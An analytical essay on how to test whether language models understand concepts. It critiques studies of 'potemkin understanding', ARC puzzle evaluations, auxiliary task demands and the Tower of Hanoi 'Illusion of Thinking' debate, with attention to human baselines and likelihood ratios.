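No human who misunderstands the concept gets every question in the keystone set right. A machine has potemkin understanding if it gets the whole keystone set right but gets other questions about the concept wrong, and each of those wrongly answered questions is a potemkin. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look as if there were something behind them.

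Suppose that people misunderstand the haiku in only two ways. Some think that its lines have five, eight and five syllables (an example from Mancoridis and colleagues), and others accept any three lines with seventeen syllables in total. Suppose also that a machine has learned from many poems about nature, and that it applies the right rule to poems on that subject but accepts any three lines about anything else. The table shows how each judges three poems, with mistakes in bold.

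| Poem | Is it a haiku? | Person who expects 5-8-5 | Person who counts to seventeen | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a pond, 5-7-5 | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| About a pond, 7-5-5 | No | No | **Yes** | No |
| About a parking fine, 4-4-4 | No | No | No | **Yes** |

The two pond poems form a keystone set because each confused pupil gets a different one wrong, so the test needs both poems to catch both pupils. The machine gets both right, but its misreading shows only on the parking-fine poem, which a teacher would have no reason to include, since both pupils read it correctly.

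Mancoridis and colleagues prove that a keystone set is a valid test for language models if F_l = F_h, and their introduction goes further, claiming that tests designed for humans are valid only if machines misunderstand in the same way. But equal sets are sufficient for validity, not necessary. The test needs only this:

no f in F_l, other than f\* itself, agrees with f\* on every x in S

For example, a machine that counted letters instead of syllables would have a misreading that few people share, so the two sets would differ. But it would also reject the first pond poem, and so fail the keystone set. If that were the only way a machine could go wrong, the test would be valid for machines.

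The weaker condition is useful because a tester can get closer to meeting it by adding questions. A tester who suspects that a machine has learned only about nature poems can check by asking about a poem on a parking fine. Teachers know which mistakes to test for because they have seen thousands of confused pupils, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways machines get confused.

There is some evidence that machines differ from people here. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) took two experiments in which people had listed properties of abstract concepts and repeated them with 21 language models. The models mentioned internal states less often than people did and abstract properties more often. Their answers correlated very poorly with people's but well with one another's, and larger models were no closer to people. When asked for ratings instead, the models showed a reasonable grasp of the categories,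 so the impression a tester got from only one of these outputs would have depended on which one they used. But unusual associations don't necessarily lead to wrong classifications, so this is only indirect evidence of misreadings that would pass a keystone set.

The framework also makes no allowance for occasional mistakes. An interpretation is a fixed function, and a single wrong verdict makes it different from f\*. By that standard, a poet who once miscounts a syllable doesn't understand haiku. A language model may also answer the same question differently on two occasions, and then no single f describes it. Experimenters therefore have to measure how often a subject makes mistakes and decide what error rate still counts as understanding.

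### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones, asking seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as the haiku and slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly in 94.2 per cent of cases. A subject that had memorised a glossary might do as well, so the likelihood ratio for these definitions is close to 1.

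The models then had to apply the concepts they had correctly defined. They classified examples, produced new ones under set conditions, and edited examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The share of wrong answers on these tasks, called the "potemkin rate", averaged 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both producing and editing.

The researchers doubled the first of these figures because classification has two possible answers and they wanted a rate of 1 to mean that a model did no better than chance. The models got about 27 per cent of the classifications wrong, so classification was the easiest of the three tasks by raw errors but the hardest by the published rates. Doubling makes sense if a subject knows some answers and guesses the rest, because half of the guesses will be right by luck and twice the error rate is then the share of questions on which it guessed. It makes less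 sense for a subject that consistently follows a wrong rule.

Results also varied widely between subjects and tasks, which the averages don't show. When the models had to produce examples from game theory, Gemini 2.0 failed every time, whereas Claude 3.5 failed on about two concepts in nine. Some of the examples were hard to produce, such as a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (ones where nobody can gain without somebody else losing). A model could know what the term means and still fail to find nine pairs of payoffs that meet the condition.

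Classifying psychological biases had a different problem. The examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct label was the majority verdict of three psychologists. DeepSeek-R1 got 41 per cent of these wrong, but only 9 per cent of the game theory examples, where a calculation settles the answer. Some of that difference may come from debatable labels on the Reddit posts.

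People who understood the concepts might also have got some of the Reddit posts wrong, but nobody measured this. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think a human who understood the concept wouldn't make. In one, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, completes a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then recognises that it doesn't. Such examples are convincing individually, but they don't provide a human error rate to compare with 27 or 40 per cent.

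A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, makes the same complaint and adds that a definition may not be a keystone even for humans, because students do memorise definitions to pass exams. The critic guesses that people would still do better than the models, with error rates below 20 to 30 per cent. That range comes from the post's own corrected table, which wrongly halves the rates for producing and editing as well as classifying, so the real gap may be larger than the post suggests.

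Adding to a weak keystone produced only modest gains in a further analysis by Mancoridis and colleagues, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications before testing a model on ten more. A human comparison group would be more useful than a longer keystone set, because it would show whether people who define a concept well also use it well, and how hard the questions are.

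### A model as its own examiner

Hiring experts to mark answers is expensive, so Mancoridis and colleagues also had nine models check their own work. Each model wrote examples and non-examples of the 32 concepts, then judged in a separate query whether each one was an example. On average, the models contradicted themselves about 11 per cent of the time, which the paper doubles to give an "incoherence" score of 0.22. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases and o3-mini in under 2 per cent.

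Contradictions like these are evidence against a stable grasp of the concept. Consistency is weaker evidence for one, because a pupil who wrongly thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will write poems in that form and approve them all when asked to check them.

The researchers then extended self-checking into a general procedure:

1. The model answers a question correctly from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions.
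2. It writes five more questions about the same concept.
3. It answers each of them, and also writes a version of the answer with a subtle error.
4. In a new prompt, it grades an answer as correct or incorrect.

Each grade that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin. The resulting rate was 0.62, which Mancoridis and colleagues call a lower bound on the true rate. They argue that if a model marks its own answer as wrong, either the answer or the grade was wrong, and both are failures to understand. In their example, Claude correctly works out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejects its own answer. The count also misses any wrong answer that the model approves.

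The models' grades differed from the expected ones 31 per cent of the time. One mistake is enough to make an answer and its grade disagree, so 31 disagreements in 100 pairs imply at least 31 mistakes among 200 outputs. The lower bound on how often a model gets something wrong is therefore 15.5 per cent. The disagreement rate is twice that, and the figure of 0.62, which this reasoning doesn't support, is doubled again.

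The deliberately altered answers weaken the argument further. If a model tries to add an error but leaves the answer correct, and then rightly grades it as correct, the procedure records a potemkin. The failure to add an error may have little to do with the model's understanding of the concept.

A grader's general tendency to reject answers can also affect the score. If half of the answers contain planted errors, a grader that calls everything incorrect will give the expected grade half of the time and get a potemkin rate of 1, whatever it understands. The prompt encouraged harsh grading by telling models to accept only answers that were "completely correct", reasoning included. Gemini 2.0 had a rate of 0.86 on this procedure but contradicted itself in under 5 per cent of cases on the simpler one. The LessWrong post reported a similar mismatch in reasoning models but left it unexplained.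 Harsh grading is one possible explanation.

Newer models do have habits of rejecting or accepting definitions too readily. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 4,618 definitions from an international standard and a subtly false version of each, made by deleting a phrase or replacing key words. Most of the models caught the false definitions but also rejected many true ones, sometimes inventing faults. The researchers had expected the models to recognise the true definitions almost perfectly and have trouble with the false ones. Opus 4.6, unlike most of the others, tended to notice a problem and accept the definition anyway.

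Mancoridis and colleagues could reply that a grader who rejects a correct answer has misunderstood it, which may be true in the case of the third cousins. But if a grader rejects true definitions at about the same rate in every field, strictness is the more likely explanation, and the procedure can't distinguish strictness from misunderstanding. The procedure also doesn't start from a keystone, because a subject can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The self-grading results show that these models were unreliable at answering, grading or both, but not how often they misunderstood a concept.

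### Newer models and rules they can't have memorised

Definitions were the easiest output for the models of 2025. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied a similar design to ARC puzzles, where definitions were among the hardest outputs. This is probably because a puzzle's rule has no textbook definition to memorise. The model also had to write its definition as a computer program, which the researchers ran on about 300 examples of the puzzle.

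Five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, attempted 400 published puzzles and 50 new ones. Besides filling in the usual missing grid, each model had five other tasks: write a program, classify five pairs of grids, produce a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output grid to a possible input. On the published puzzles, the models filled in the missing grid 63 to 89 per cent of the time, but succeeded at all five other tasks on only 21 to 58 per cent of puzzles. On the new puzzles, they succeeded at all five 1 to 8 per cent of the time.

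Part of this drop is arithmetic, as with Kosinski's sixteen-prompt tasks, because a subject has to pass everything to score. The models passed all five tasks more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated, because they tended to pass or fail several tasks on the same puzzle. The joint score was still informative, because it ranked some models differently from the usual score. Kimi K2.5 filled in 63 per cent of the missing grids and MiniMax M2.5 filled in 73 per cent, but Kimi passed all five tasks nearly twice as often.

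Beger, Yi and Mitchell report that when a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, its answer agreed with its own program only 21 per cent of the time on the published puzzles. They take this as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly, but the figure was almost bound to be low, because a correct program will almost always disagree with a wrong answer. The models also did each task in a separate session, without their program in front of them. It would be more useful to know how often a model that had written a correct program went on to get another task wrong.

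The researchers also compared variety with repetition by retesting GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed everything. Asking for five different outputs exposed a failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, while asking for the same output five times exposed one in 20.2 per cent. Most of that difference came from one task, producing a new pair, and without it the figures were 15.0 and 14.4 per cent. Varying the outputs therefore helps a tester, but probably less than one might hope.

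Like the study that inspired it, *PotARCin* has no proper human baseline. Two or three members of the team tried each new puzzle, and the puzzle stayed in the set if at least one of them filled in the missing grid. Nobody checked whether people could do all five tasks. The models also mostly ran with little time to reason, so their scores may understate what they can do.

Other recent work has found the same gap between stating knowledge and using it in other subjects. *CORE* (2025) reports that models which had failed a mathematics exercise could usually still recite the definition it depended on. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model correctly answered 99.4 per cent of questions about what characters in short stories knew or believed, but only 27.5 per cent of questions that required it to apply this by predicting or judging their behaviour.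 The gap was much smaller on a second set of stories, and on a third a Qwen model did slightly better on one kind of question about behaviour than on those about knowledge or belief, so the gap isn't a fixed property of language models.

A subject may understand a concept and still fail to use it. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes out a correct algorithm but makes a mistake carrying it out, usually by losing track of a value that changes between steps. People who can explain long division make similar mistakes. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) describes a failure that looks more like misplaced politeness. A model correctly rejected the claim that quenching and tempering are the same metallurgical process. But when a question stated this claim and then asked about something else, models answered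 the question and ignored the false claim. A tester who wants to know whether a model understands quenching should therefore ask about it directly.

### Right grids and wrong rules

All of these designs score one output at a time. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to fill in the missing grid of each puzzle and also state the rule in words. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a set of 480 in the style of ARC, built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

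The researchers sorted the stated rules by hand into three groups: rules the puzzle's designers intended, unintended rules that still fitted all the examples, and wrong rules. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead ranked the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that stood for each shape's colour, and removed the first two. This fitted the examples, but the numbers were only labels for the colours, and their order was not supposed to matter.

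The table combines the two scores for o3, which could also write and run programs. The model received each puzzle either as text or as an image. The figures are shares of all 480 puzzles, calculated from the published percentages.

| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Right grid, intended rule | 55% | 20% |
| Right grid, other rule | 21% | 9% |
| Wrong grid, intended rule | 2% | 20% |
| Wrong grid, other or unclear rule | 22% | 51% |

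o3 produced the correct grid for 76 per cent of the puzzles when they were presented as text, slightly above the human average of 73, and for 29 per cent when they were presented as images. The gap was smaller for the rules it stated, which matched the intended rule 57 per cent of the time with text and 40 per cent with images. With images, o3 often found the rule but failed to produce the correct grid, partly because it misread the picture. Grid accuracy alone therefore overstated its grasp of the concepts with text and understated it with images.

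Beger and colleagues found that people also sometimes gave unintended or wrong rules for correct grids, about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for o3. The human figure counts every correct grid, including the 19 per cent for which people gave no usable rule. Among the rules the researchers could classify, the figure was 9 per cent. People saw only images, so nobody knows whether they would have used the colour numbers if given them.

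A solver that uses an unintended rule hasn't always misunderstood the task. If two rules fit every example, a solver who has never seen colours has little reason to prefer the one about objects. But whether the rule was the intended one matters here, because the claim at issue was that the models had the human-like abstractions ARC was meant to test.

Testing a rule on more inputs is another way to catch an accidental success. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts, with ten missing grids in each instead of three. The best of the openly available models they tested got 63 per cent of the grids right, but every one of those models got all ten right on fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. If its errors had been unrelated, the best model would have completed only about 1 per cent of the puzzles, so the models had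 probably found a workable rule for many of the puzzles they completed. This test doesn't require anyone to read and sort written rules, but ten correct grids don't show which rule a model used.

### When an explanation is evidence

A tester can treat an explanation as the answer to a further question, such as why a poem isn't a haiku, and mark it right or wrong like any other answer. A tester can also treat it as a report of how the subject reached its first answer. A subject may pass in the first way and fail in the second by giving an excellent reason that played no part in its decision. People can misreport themselves too. Hans's questioners, for example, would sincerely have said that they were keeping still.

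Beger and colleagues wanted to use the stated rules as reports of how the model produced its grids, so they checked whether each rule described the grid that came with it. It did in more than 90 per cent of cases, whether the grid was right or wrong. This excludes a model that states a plausible rule and draws something unrelated, but a model could still find the grid by some other method and then describe what it has drawn.

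A wrong output that matches a model's stated rule is stronger evidence that the model used the rule than a correct output that matches. Many methods lead to the correct grid, so producing it is weak evidence that the model used the correct rule it stated. But suppose a model states Gemini's odd rule about size and colour numbers, and its grid lacks exactly the two shapes that this rule picks out. Few other methods would produce that grid, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the stated rule is high.

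An explanation becomes much better evidence when it predicts answers that the subject hasn't given yet. If a model ranks shapes by colour number, changing the numbers should change which shapes it removes. If it instead removes the top and bottom shapes, as a person would, the change should make no difference. The tester can then run the altered puzzle and compare the two answers, as with any other pair of inputs.

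Beger and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-5.2, replacing the digits that stand for colours in ordinary ARC puzzles with symbols such as "&" and "?". The model's score on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles fell from 77 to 63 per cent in one run and from 81 to 67 in another. They concluded that the model had become too well adapted to the digits and might be using numerical shortcuts. But the score could also have fallen because rows of punctuation are less familiar than rows of digits. Reassigning the digits among the colours would separate these explanations, because the puzzles would look just as familiar and only a solver that used the size of the numbers would be misled.

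An explanation may also hold for only one attempt. When the researchers gave the three models 48 puzzle inputs three times each, the stated rule fell into the same group all three times in only about 55 per cent of cases. A tester checking a prediction drawn from a model's explanation should therefore run both the original puzzle and the altered one several times and compare how often each answer appears.

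## Setting conditions for a subject that is not human

Test conditions designed for people can hide what a machine can do. For example, a tester who scored only the grids that o3 produced for ConceptARC's picture puzzles would have marked it down partly for misreading the images. But a tester who loosens the conditions enough will end up giving credit to a machine that understands nothing.

### The economy of Bolivia

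Philosophers met this problem before language models existed. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block examined the theory that a mental state such as pain consists in its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. Anyone who holds this theory has to say what counts as an input or an output. Block calls a theory chauvinist if it denies minds to things that have them, and liberal if it attributes minds to things that don't.

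If the theory describes outputs as movements of arms and legs, and inputs as light and sound reaching eyes and ears, it excludes a snake-like creature with a mind, and one that communicates through magnetic fields. If it describes inputs and outputs as nerve impulses, it excludes anything without nerves, including every computer.

The obvious way to include subjects that are not human is to describe outputs abstractly, as "output 1", "output 2" and so on, and require only the right pattern of causes among them. Block objected that the economy of Bolivia could then meet the conditions. A wealthy sheik could take control of it and arrange its credits and debits to match the pattern of his own mind, using any economic quantity he liked, even the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments. Block thought it beyond dispute that the economy could not have mental states.

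Block doubts that any description avoids both faults. He imagines someone so badly burned that she can communicate only through her brain waves, by thinking an exciting thought for a dot in Morse code and a dull one for a dash, so that her brain is part of her output device. Functionalists say that minds could be made of indefinitely many materials with no physical description in common, so they can hardly expect outputs to have a common physical description. Block thinks this puts the burden of proof on functionalists but does not refute them.

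A tester has an easier job. Functionalists want to define the mind in non-mental terms, so they can't list "punching the offending person" as an output. A tester can simply write "answers the question correctly" and let a competent marker decide. The tester also needs conditions for one subject, not for every possible mind. But the same choice comes up on a smaller scale, for example in testing whether a language model can tell grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones:

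| Output that counts | Risk |
|---|---|
| Saying aloud which of two sentences is wrong | Chauvinist: no text-only model can do it |
| Typing "1" or "2" when asked which sentence is better | Somewhat chauvinist: the model may know the grammar but mishandle the question |
| Giving the better sentence a higher probability | Somewhat liberal: the model may be unable to use the distinction for anything else |
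| Having some internal number that happens to match the right answers | Liberal: with enough numbers to search, one will match by luck |

The last row is the Bolivian case. Like the guesser in Shieber's example, a random yes-or-no signal gets twenty out of twenty two-way questions right about once in a million tries. A language model contains billions of numbers, so someone who searches them after the test should expect to find a perfect match. The tester can guard against such chance matches by choosing the number before testing it on new sentences.

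### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence, the knowledge that underlies an ability, from performance, what the subject visibly does. Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965, and Chaz Firestone applied it to comparisons between people and machines in 2020. A student who cheats in an exam can perform well without competence, and one who panics can perform badly despite having it.

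Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, worry that talk of "knowledge" assumes a human subject, so they define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions. This is close to Block's idea of a capacity. They complain that researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models in one direction only, looking for tricks when a model succeeds but assuming a simple lack of ability when it fails. They suspect this comes from a reasonable wish not to credit machines with human qualities too readily.

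They call the mistake auxiliary oversight, which means overlooking causes of failure unrelated to the ability being tested. The most common cause is an auxiliary demand, something the test requires besides that ability.

Auxiliary demands, such as a confusing format, weaken the evidence from failures much more than the evidence from successes. Suppose that a subject that understands gets 95 per cent of the questions right, and one that doesn't gets 5 per cent. A wrong answer then divides the odds of understanding by 19. Now suppose that a confusing format makes both subjects miss 60 per cent of the questions they would otherwise get right, so that their success rates fall to 38 and 2 per cent. A right answer still multiplies the odds by 19, but a wrong one multiplies them by 0.63, which makes it only weak evidence against understanding.

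### Asking for a judgement or reading the probabilities

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) measured the effect of such demands by testing 13 openly available models on the same material with a more demanding and a less demanding method. The models had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters.

| Ability | More demanding | Less demanding |
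|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and tempting answers |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Ask which word comes next | Read the probability of the right word |
| Recognising grammatical sentences | Ask which of two sentences is better | Compare the probabilities of the sentences |

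In one of the tempting problems, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but many people answer $3.

The less demanding methods use the fact that a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying these together gives the probability of a whole sentence:

P(sentence) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × P(third token, given the first two) × …

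A model that has learned the grammar should give "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied". The tester can compare the two probabilities without asking the model a question, so the model can't fail by misunderstanding one. If the tester asks which sentence is better, the model has to interpret the request, compare the sentences and match its choice to "1" or "2".

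The less demanding method generally gave higher scores. The gap between the methods was significantly smaller in larger models for every ability except resisting tempting answers, although the result for grammar was only just significant and one family of models didn't fit the pattern. Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training, and its abilities appeared earlier with the less demanding method.

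Guessing could account for part of this. Suppose a model can answer a share s of the questions and guesses on the rest when given two options. It writes the right answer with probability s, but picks it with probability s + (1 − s)/2. If s is 20 per cent, it scores 20 per cent writing and 60 per cent picking, and its odds of being right are six times as high when it picks. If s is 90 per cent, it scores 90 and 95 per cent, and the odds are only about twice as high. Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds, so the gap would shrink as models improved even if writing an answer imposed no extra demand. The grammar result doesn't have this weakness, because guessing scores 50 per cent under both methods.

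They also point out that a test with fewer auxiliary demands isn't necessarily easier. Turning sums into stories means an arithmetic test also requires reading comprehension, while using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder. A tester could remove the stories and use larger numbers to make a harder test of arithmetic alone.

Researchers who study infants and animals have long had to work around such demands. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, although they can't yet say its name. In the mirror test, an animal sees its reflection with a mark on its body, and touching the mark counts as recognising itself. An animal that recognises itself but doesn't care about the mark will still fail. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* advises suiting a test to the subject's own senses and limits. This advice also applies to cases like the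 large numbers that Voudouris and colleagues mention, which are split awkwardly into tokens.

The right method depends on the claim. If a model gives the better sentence a slightly higher probability but picks the wrong one when asked, that is evidence that it tracks grammar, but not that it can correct someone's English, which includes understanding the question. Comparing probabilities is also not always possible, and Hu and Frank couldn't test models whose makers withhold them.

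### When an allowance becomes an excuse

Misleading failures can have causes other than auxiliary demands. Millière and Rathkopf also discuss limits on how much computation a model can do before it answers. Their example is an experimental model that can refine its internal state for as many rounds as the tester allows. The model had to fill in the missing word in a story about someone who was making lamps from glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few rounds it preferred "jars", and after more rounds it preferred "glow sticks", the correct answer. Another cause is interference. Small networks trained on a kind of clock arithmetic learned a general method but kept making mistakes for a while, because answers they had memorised earlier interfered with it.

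Millière and Rathkopf borrow Block's word "chauvinism" for a different mistake. Mechanistic chauvinism, as they call it, is the assumption that a machine lacks real competence because it succeeds by a method people don't use. Block's judge makes a similar mistake in rejecting a witness for its machine-like style. Millière and Rathkopf would agree with Levesque that a model can add if it has a general method, however unfamiliar, but not if it has only a table of memorised sums.

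One might object that human thought has to be the yardstick because it is the only undisputed example of thinking with language. Millière and Rathkopf agree that testers have to start from human abilities, but only as a guide to what to look for. Testers should investigate whether a machine has to share any further feature of the human ability, rather than settle the question in advance by definition.

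A machine's defenders can use these points to excuse many failures. If every failure can be blamed on the format, the tokens or a lack of time, no output counts against the claim that the machine understands, and the test becomes as liberal as the theory that would attribute a mind to Bolivia's economy.

A dispute about letter patterns shows how to tell an excuse for a model's failure from an explanation of it. In these problems, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models did as well as people on such problems. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then used an alphabet in a scrambled order, and the models' scores fell. Webb's group replied that the new version requires counting places in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a program. People have to count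 too, but they can look back at the printed alphabet, which may make counting easier for them.

A tester could check this reply. If a model fails because it can't count, it should also fail when asked only which letter comes two places after G in the scrambled alphabet, and it should solve the patterns once it can use a program to count. If it answers the counting question easily but still gets the patterns wrong, an inability to count doesn't explain its errors.

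The help also has to remove the demand without supplying the ability. Worked examples may clarify what the tester wants, but they may also teach a trick that works on every question in the test. Hans also did far better under conditions his questioners thought fair. A tester can check for this by giving the same help to a subject known to lack the ability, such as a much weaker model, and seeing whether its score rises too.

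### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple started the best-known argument about test conditions with *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which write out long private working before they answer, on four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of discs sits on one of three pegs, with the largest disc at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then moves the largest disc, then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one (1, 3, 7, 15), so n discs take 2^n − 1 moves.

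The models had to list every move. Each could write up to 64,000 tokens, and the researchers analysed 25 attempts at each size, keeping only those in the requested format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, but the models began to fail at seven or eight, and with more discs their accuracy fell to almost zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less private reasoning, although they were well below the token limit. Giving them the solution method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked generalisable reasoning beyond a certain complexity.

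Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen's first objection was that long answers don't fit. A move takes about ten tokens to write, which gives the figures in the third column below. The last two columns show the chance of a flawless list if a subject gets each move right 99 or 99.9 per cent of the time and its errors are independent.

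| Discs | Moves | Tokens | Flawless at 99% per move | Flawless at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Almost nil | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost nil | Almost nil |

Listing the moves for a 15-disc Tower of Hanoi would take five times the token limit, so failing at that size is not evidence about a model's reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped all puzzles with more than 12 discs. But the models' accuracy collapsed with far fewer discs. The moves for eight discs take about 2,550 tokens, or 4 per cent of the limit, though the model's private working also uses some of it.

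Lawsen admits this and suggests that the models chose to stop early. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain some incomplete lists, but not wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight discs the first mistake typically came around move 40 of 255.

Lawsen's second objection, that some of the puzzles were impossible to solve, was correct. In another of the puzzles, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. With a boat for three, there is no solution for six pairs or more, yet the models scored zero for not finding one. Shojaee and colleagues removed these impossible puzzles as well. They kept their conclusion because the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and three pairs need only 11 crossings.

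Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. This tests something different from asking for a list of moves, because writing the program requires knowing or remembering the method but not making any moves, while writing the list requires making 32,767 moves in a row without a slip.

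Shojaee and colleagues reply that the program is probably in the models' training data, so writing it shows little. That is a good objection, because a memoriser would be about as likely to write the program as a subject that understands, which makes the likelihood ratio close to 1. They also cite the Chinese room to argue that a subject can use tools well without understanding. But Searle's man uses no tools. He follows rules by hand, and that skill would make him very good at listing moves. The Chinese room is therefore at least as good a reason to distrust the list of moves as to distrust the program.

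### What the re-tests changed

Later studies changed individual conditions to find out why the models had failed. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently at around eight discs, so the length of a single answer can't have been the only cause. On river crossings that had a solution, the same model did well even with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where there are few solutions. The number of moves is evidently a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

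The researchers' result doesn't establish their conclusion that the Tower of Hanoi was difficult because of its structure rather than the length of the output. Splitting the list of moves into short pieces doesn't reduce the number that have to be right, so small errors would still add up to a failure by eight or ten discs.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, blame execution, meaning the carrying out of a plan, as opposed to planning. If a subject gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it has an even chance of completing

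H = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

steps. That is 69 steps at 99 per cent and 693 at 99.9 per cent. Making ten times fewer errors therefore allows ten times as many steps, but in the Tower of Hanoi this adds only three or so discs.

One experiment isolated execution by giving models a list of words, each with a number, and then calling out words one at a time while the model kept a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but without written working, even the best model in the first group tested was wrong more often than not within 15 turns. Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, and models made more mistakes when errors were planted in the record of earlier turns. This may be why the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi looks steeper than a constant error rate would predict. Reasoning models did not make more mistakes after seeing earlier ones. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps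 in one go, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

Shojaee and colleagues found that supplying the method made no difference, and took this as a sign that the models couldn't follow logical steps. Sinha and colleagues see it as what one would expect if the models already knew the method but made mistakes while applying it. The two groups largely agree about what happened, but disagree about whether reliable execution is part of reasoning or an auxiliary demand. The answer depends on the claim being tested. A person who explains the puzzle perfectly but loses her place at move 40 understands it, even though she can't be relied on to carry out a 255-step procedure.

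Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) made the most extreme change of conditions in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They had a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, solve the 20-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and it made no errors. Each request supplied the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for a single move and the resulting position. The software discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other.

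If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree with each other, the chance that the right move wins by k votes is

p^k ÷ (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p at 99.9 per cent and k at 3, a wrong move wins about one vote in a billion. If errors are independent, the chance of any error in a million moves is then about one in a thousand. Without voting, the chance of completing all million moves without an error would be practically zero. *LEAD* (2026) also supplied the strategy and found that breaking the task into parts was essential for long runs.

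The researchers gave GPT-4.1 mini the plan, so the model only had to apply a rule to one position and work out the resulting position. The software settled each answer by vote and passed the new position to the next request. A score of 20 discs instead of eight therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 mini understands the puzzle better than the reasoning models did. As with the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, a reader needs to know what the software did before deciding what the score is evidence of.

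| What the tester asks for | What the subject has to supply | What a success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Every move in one answer | The method, and long flawless execution | Mechanical rule-following, as in Searle's room |
| A program | The method in code | A memorised program |
| A few moves at a time | The method, with errors still adding up | Mechanical rule-following |
| One move, with strategy and voting | One correct use of a stated rule, and the resulting position | Whether it could find or explain the strategy |

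None of these is a good test of whether a model understands how the puzzle works. A better probe might start from a random legal position and ask for the first move of the shortest solution. Fifteen discs can stand in 3^15 positions, or more than 14 million, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answer. It can find the move by working down from the largest disc in at most 15 short steps, and the answer fits on one line. Each position has only two or three legal moves, so a guess will often be right, and the tester would have to use a dozen or more positions.

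### Comparing a machine with people

Shojaee and colleagues compared models with one another, not with people. Sinha and colleagues remark that people usually get better at a task as they practise it, but they didn't test people on their running-total task. Most people would probably make a mistake writing out 1,023 moves, especially without discs to look at. Without human scores, we can't tell whether the collapse is specific to machines or happens to people too.

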